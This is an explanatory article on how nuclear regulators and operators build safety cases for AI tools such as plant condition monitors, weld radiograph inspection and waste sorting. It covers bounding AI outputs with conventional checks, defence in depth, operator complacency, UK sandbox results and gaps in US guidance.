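The requirements are probably the hardest part of the safety case. Testers can check a fixed alarm just above and just below its limit, but "departs from normal operation" has no such boundary. For example, a pump may vibrate slightly more after a repair without being any less safe. Unless someone has decided whether the monitor should flag that change, nobody can tell whether the absence of an alert is an error. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR by the British safety consultancy Adelard, identifies this lack of specification as one reason hazard analysis is so difficult for AI. ONR similarly says that without complete requirements, a risk assessment has no clear standard for judging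 failures.

As evidence, RegLab participants wanted data that were representative and well governed, not merely plentiful. As with the aircraft engine tool, more years of normal readings would not make up for a shortage of confirmed faults. They suggested having the data independently verified and keeping records that let an auditor trace the data to their origin. They also wanted tight limits to stop the AI from operating in conditions it was not trained on.

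The evidence also has to remain valid. ONR expects a company to have a way to decide which changes matter, but does not expect it to repeat all the tests after every change. Adelard mostly assumes that the model stays fixed in service, because the safety case for a model that keeps learning would have to cover every way it might change, which Adelard considers usually infeasible.

### Why an explanation is not enough

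In NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the participants' main conclusion about explainability is that it is essential, but not enough where a failure could seriously affect safety. They wanted AI systems to "show their working" in a form that auditors can check and quantify.

As with SHAP and LIME, an accurate explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and an engineer with two minutes to act may not find the error in time.

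Missed faults are a bigger difficulty. A monitor normally explains only the faults it flags, so a missed fault comes with no explanation. The monitor could in principle explain why it classified each of its 500 signals as normal, but nobody would read 500 explanations every minute.

The participants chose to keep defence in depth, which means having several independent safety barriers so that one failure does not cause an accident. They were particularly firm about diverse and redundant barriers when they considered using AI to justify running closer to the limits.

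### "It rarely fails" and "the plant stays safe"

A company could defend the monitor by claiming that the AI rarely fails, or that the plant stays safe when it does. These claims require quite different evidence.

According to the three regulators' joint paper, nobody yet has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail as part of a larger system, so it is hard to trust one with a safety function. The regulators also doubt that testing alone can give significant assurance for most AI systems, because they have so many possible internal states.

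Engineers can still measure how often a model is wrong on a set of test cases, and for some tasks that may be enough. ONR's 2026 exercise considered software that looks for defects in radiographs of welds. The target was the industry's existing standard of detecting 90% of the defects that require action, at 95% confidence. If the test cases are independent and representative, 29 detections without a miss would meet it.

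Safety functions often need far lower failure rates. A component would have to pass about 30,000 tests without a failure to show, at the same confidence level, that it fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. The tests would also have to resemble the conditions in which the plant will need the component, and nobody knows exactly what the conditions in a rare accident would be. An error rate from tests is therefore useful evidence, but it can't be treated as the probability that the component will fail in the plant.

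A company that claims the plant stays safe when the AI fails doesn't need a precise failure rate for the AI. It can assume that the AI gives the wrong answer and use existing nuclear engineering methods to work out what happens next. The regulators suggest surrounding the AI with the simplest technology that can stop an unknown failure from causing harm. The calibration monitoring that the NRC approved in 2021 involves no AI, but it has a similar safeguard, since technicians still calibrate some transmitters directly.

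Adelard likewise recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. In its summary of research it commissioned, ONR says that researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure the safety and security of AI used on its own where failure would have significant consequences. According to the same research, plants could still use AI successfully in many applications if they combined it with other technologies.

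### How a simple check limits an error

Suppose an AI recommends small changes to the pressurizer's pressure setting, which is normally 2235 psig. A faulty reading leads it to recommend 2330, just below the pressure at which the relief valves open. A few lines of conventional code reject any setting below 2225 or above 2245. The AI can therefore move the setting by no more than 10 psi, whatever goes wrong inside it, and the reactor still trips automatically at 2385. Engineers can analyse a 10 psi change without understanding the neural network.

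The regulators describe this as bounding the AI's output with a conventional system. If every output within the bounds is safe, the safety case can rely on the bounds. Engineers must still check that the bounds are safe in every plant state in which the AI will operate, since bounds that are safe at full power could be unsafe during a cooldown.

Limiting the AI monitor's output doesn't help when it misses a fault and gives no alert. The plant needs another way to detect the fault, such as a calculation based on physics. Software could add up the water entering the reactor's cooling system, then subtract the water leaving by known routes and any increase in the amount stored. If 90 gallons a minute go in, 80 come out and the stored amount is steady, 10 gallons a minute are missing. An alarm can then sound even if the AI has detected nothing wrong.

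This check limits the harm from a missed leak. If the meters are accurate enough to reveal an imbalance of 5 gallons a minute, a steadily growing leak can get only slightly larger than that before the alarm sounds. The engineers then have to show that the plant can tolerate such a leak until the crew responds, which is a conventional engineering problem. The AI might still detect a leak of 1 gallon a minute from small changes in temperature and humidity, which would be useful, but the safety case would not depend on it.

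RegLab participants discussed such arrangements, in which rules or a physics model corroborate the AI's output, or the AI provides a second analysis alongside conventional methods. These checks cover only the faults that engineers thought of. An unfamiliar fault that the AI misses may also escape the water balance, fixed alarms and automatic trips, although these respond to effects such as low pressure, whatever the cause.

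The check also has to be independent of the AI. Suppose the AI misses 10% of leaks and the water balance misses 1%. If their errors are independent, both miss one leak in 1,000. If half of the water balance's misses come from a bad flow meter that also makes the AI miss the leak, both miss at least five leaks in 1,000.

In one of ONR's examples, software visually identifies particular items of nuclear waste, currently detecting about 80% of them, and a gamma detector then verifies the radioactivity of the items the software finds. The detector is an excellent check on those items because it does not rely on their appearance, but another step has to catch the items the software misses. The existing manual process has sent no items to the wrong waste category, and the companies want to keep that record while sorting the waste faster.

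### Running closer to the limits

The safety case is harder to make if the plant reduces its margin because it relies on the AI. Suppose operators keep a component 20 degrees below its temperature limit because a fault could heat it by 15 degrees before anyone responds. Earlier warning from the AI might let them respond after a rise of only 5 degrees, so the plant reduces the margin to 8 degrees. If the AI then misses a fault, the temperature rises by 15 degrees and passes the limit by 7 degrees.

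An automatic shutdown might prevent damage at that point. If it does, the plant stays safe when the AI fails, but it is the shutdown that makes the smaller margin acceptable. If the shutdown would come too late, the argument depends on the AI rarely failing, and the regulators know of no way to quantify its failure rate. The safety case could still give the AI some credit for reducing how often the shutdown system has to act, but only if that system is good enough without the AI.

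Relying frequently on the last barriers is a risk. In the joint paper's example, an AI reduces maintenance on a turbine, whose failure would not seem to matter much for nuclear safety. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor and places extra demands on its safety systems. If those systems still failed once in 100,000 demands, going from one demand a year to three would triple the yearly chance of a failure.

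The regulators also warn that if several plants use the same AI, it could fail in the same way at all of them. For example, if its training data did not include a certain type of valve failure, every plant using it would be unprotected against that failure.

### When the person stops checking

A company may also want to count the engineer who reviews the AI's output as a barrier. The three regulators warn that people who stop monitoring an AI because it usually works are no longer an effective backup. They also recognise the opposite problem of people distrusting the AI and second-guessing everything it does.

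A reactor trip works the same way however reliable the AI has been, but an engineer may pay less attention after coming to trust the AI. Suppose the AI misses 5% of faults, and an engineer who still studies the raw trends catches 80% of those, so together they miss 1%. If an improved AI misses only 2%, but the engineer now trusts it and catches just 20% of its misses, together they miss 1.6%, which is worse than before the AI improved.

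The numbers are invented, and researchers still disagree about how strongly such effects apply to licensed operators. But the company can't assume in its safety case that an engineer who caught 80% before the AI was introduced will keep doing so. It should measure detection with the AI in use, and preferably again after staff have worked with it for several years. Otherwise it should leave the engineer out of the calculation.

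The claim that the plant stays safe when the AI fails can still hold if engineers become complacent, as long as the barriers that don't depend on anyone's attention are sufficient. A complacent engineer loses the early warning of a leak, but the plant is still protected if the water balance or an automatic trip will catch it. For a fault that sets off no alarm, such as slow wear in a pump that runs only in emergencies, the engineer and the routine inspection may be the only barriers besides the AI. If the plant has cut back the inspection because of the AI, complacency could remove the last barrier.

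Loss of skill, which concerned RegLab participants, has a similar effect. ONR wants safety cases to consider how reliance on AI affects staff over the long term. An engineer who has not read raw trends for five years may be unable to take over when the AI is out of service, even if fully attentive. Adelard would expect even more of operators, who may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" and diagnose faults in the AI itself.

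The joint paper suggests displaying the AI's uncertainty, adding alarms for questionable performance, and training staff to recognise AI failures and take control. These measures could help, but the added alarms could also be false or fail to sound.

Spot checks also have limits. In the weld example, a radiographer would review every film on which the AI found a defect that required action, but only a sample of the films it cleared. If the AI cleared 1,000 films and missed defects in four of them, a random 5% sample would have about a 19% chance of including at least one of the four. Repeated sampling could show over time that the AI was getting worse, but it would not catch every missed defect. A radiographer who almost never finds a defect in the cleared films may also look less carefully, so it makes sense to mix in some films with known defects.

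### What the British sandboxes examined

ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes ONR's pilot with the Environment Agency as the world's first nuclear regulatory sandbox. The pilot's two applications were targeted plant maintenance and controlling robots in confined spaces, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. Adelard wrote the example safety, security and environment cases.

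The maintenance application was quite similar to the later RegLab monitor. Participants wanted to use AI and plant data to support claims about the condition of structures and components. Operations Engineer reported that they found this difficult because predictions of where defects would appear and how they would grow were uncertain, and some of the structures were very important to safety. The pilot also found that AI systems can be sensitive to changes such as a different noise level in the data, and that combining several data streams could reduce this sensitivity.

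The 2026 exercise looked at images instead of streams of sensor readings. ONR worked on the government-funded project with more than 20 people from ten organisations over seven months. Besides weld inspection and waste sorting, the participants considered software that uses video of falling sludge to estimate how runny it is. The software would recommend how full to fill a waste container, and an operator would make the final decision.

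All the software used supervised learning for a single task and did not learn in service. This makes it easier to assure than the RegLab monitor, because a radiographer can check the same film for defects. An engineer has no equally simple way to check a judgement based on hundreds of changing signals. ONR says that moving an AI to a new application requires a new assessment, so its conclusions about images are of limited use for assessing monitoring.

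Even the weld software had obvious gaps in its evidence. Its developers had trained and tested it only on images of defects, although most welds in a well-made plant have none. The tests therefore could not measure how often the software would reject a sound weld.

ONR reported no fundamental reason why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing British regulation. It added that the concepts' safety would depend on their detailed design and use, and that the findings were not a formal regulatory position. In its public announcement, ONR went further and said the project had demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses could be pursued safely. The evidence doesn't support that stronger claim, because the participants discussed designs using limited information and did not test whether any installed system was safe.

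ONR also sees an advantage in British law, which mostly sets goals and leaves companies to decide how to meet them. A company can propose a system without waiting for a detailed AI standard, but it has few accepted examples to follow. ONR acknowledges that good practice for AI in the nuclear sector has not yet had the extensive use and regulatory scrutiny needed to validate it.

### Gaps in American guidance

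The NRC has identified training and human factors as areas where its existing guidance does not fit AI. According to the joint paper, reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it isn't working as expected, but many AI systems give them little information about how an input leads to an output. Training that relies on an operator's knowledge of the circuit would need to be replaced.

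NRC's *AI Workshops* shows that the agency was working on both the guidance and an example in September 2025. Matt Dennis, one of the joint paper's main authors, was due to speak about a working group on regulatory gaps. The programme also included a tabletop study (an analysis done on paper) of the safety of machine-learning condition monitoring. Argonne National Laboratory took part, and the subject is close to the RegLab monitor.

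The joint paper suggests how a company could deal with such gaps in the meantime. A company that wanted an AI to help control-room operators make decisions would start with existing standards for control rooms, software and the classification of safety systems. It would then identify where the AI did not fit them and reduce the remaining risk, either with AI-specific techniques or with a conventional system that met the standards in full.

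This is advice about principles and changes no American requirement. The three regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that any future guidance or rules will go through each agency's normal process. RegLab participants recommended that working groups write good-practice guidance on testing AI, setting its boundaries, managing the remaining risk, and training both developers and plant staff. Such guidance could fill some gaps, but it would have no legal force until a regulator adopted it.

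### Criticism of the regulators' approach

Sandboxes bring regulators close to the companies they regulate. ONR's stated aim in 2026 was to accelerate the safe use of AI, and its partners stood to gain an estimated £20 million from the weld software on a typical new plant and between £100 million and £500 million from the sludge software. A regulator that has helped a company develop an idea may find it harder to reject the finished product.

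ONR responds that an independent regulatory team will make any future decision. This should help, but few specialists understand both AI and nuclear safety, so the team may have to rely on people who took part in the sandbox. Regulators also have to learn about the technology, and it is better to find a missing requirement in a workshop than after a plant has bought the software.

In a report for the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra criticised using AI to speed up nuclear licensing, including by drafting licensing documents. In April 2026, Nuclear News reported that the US Department of Energy had completed a demonstration in which a tool from Everstar generated a chapter of a licence application.

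This criticism applies only partly to monitoring. An engineer who doubts a monitor's warning can often inspect the pump, whereas a mistaken safety analysis may have no physical sign until an accident. But engineers have time to review a document before anyone relies on it, and they may not have time to check a live warning.

Both uses could weaken people's understanding of the plant. Engineers who write a safety analysis have to think through how the plant could fail, and those who study raw trends learn how the equipment behaves. If software does most of this work, engineers may be less able to notice its mistakes.

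The risks would combine if a company used AI to draft the safety case for an AI monitor. A fault missing from the monitor's training data might also be missing from the safety case, leaving a reviewer to think of it unaided. An international pilot considered AI-generated safety documents in 2024, and Sefta and Smeatham list using AI to develop safety cases among the topics for the remaining RegLabs.
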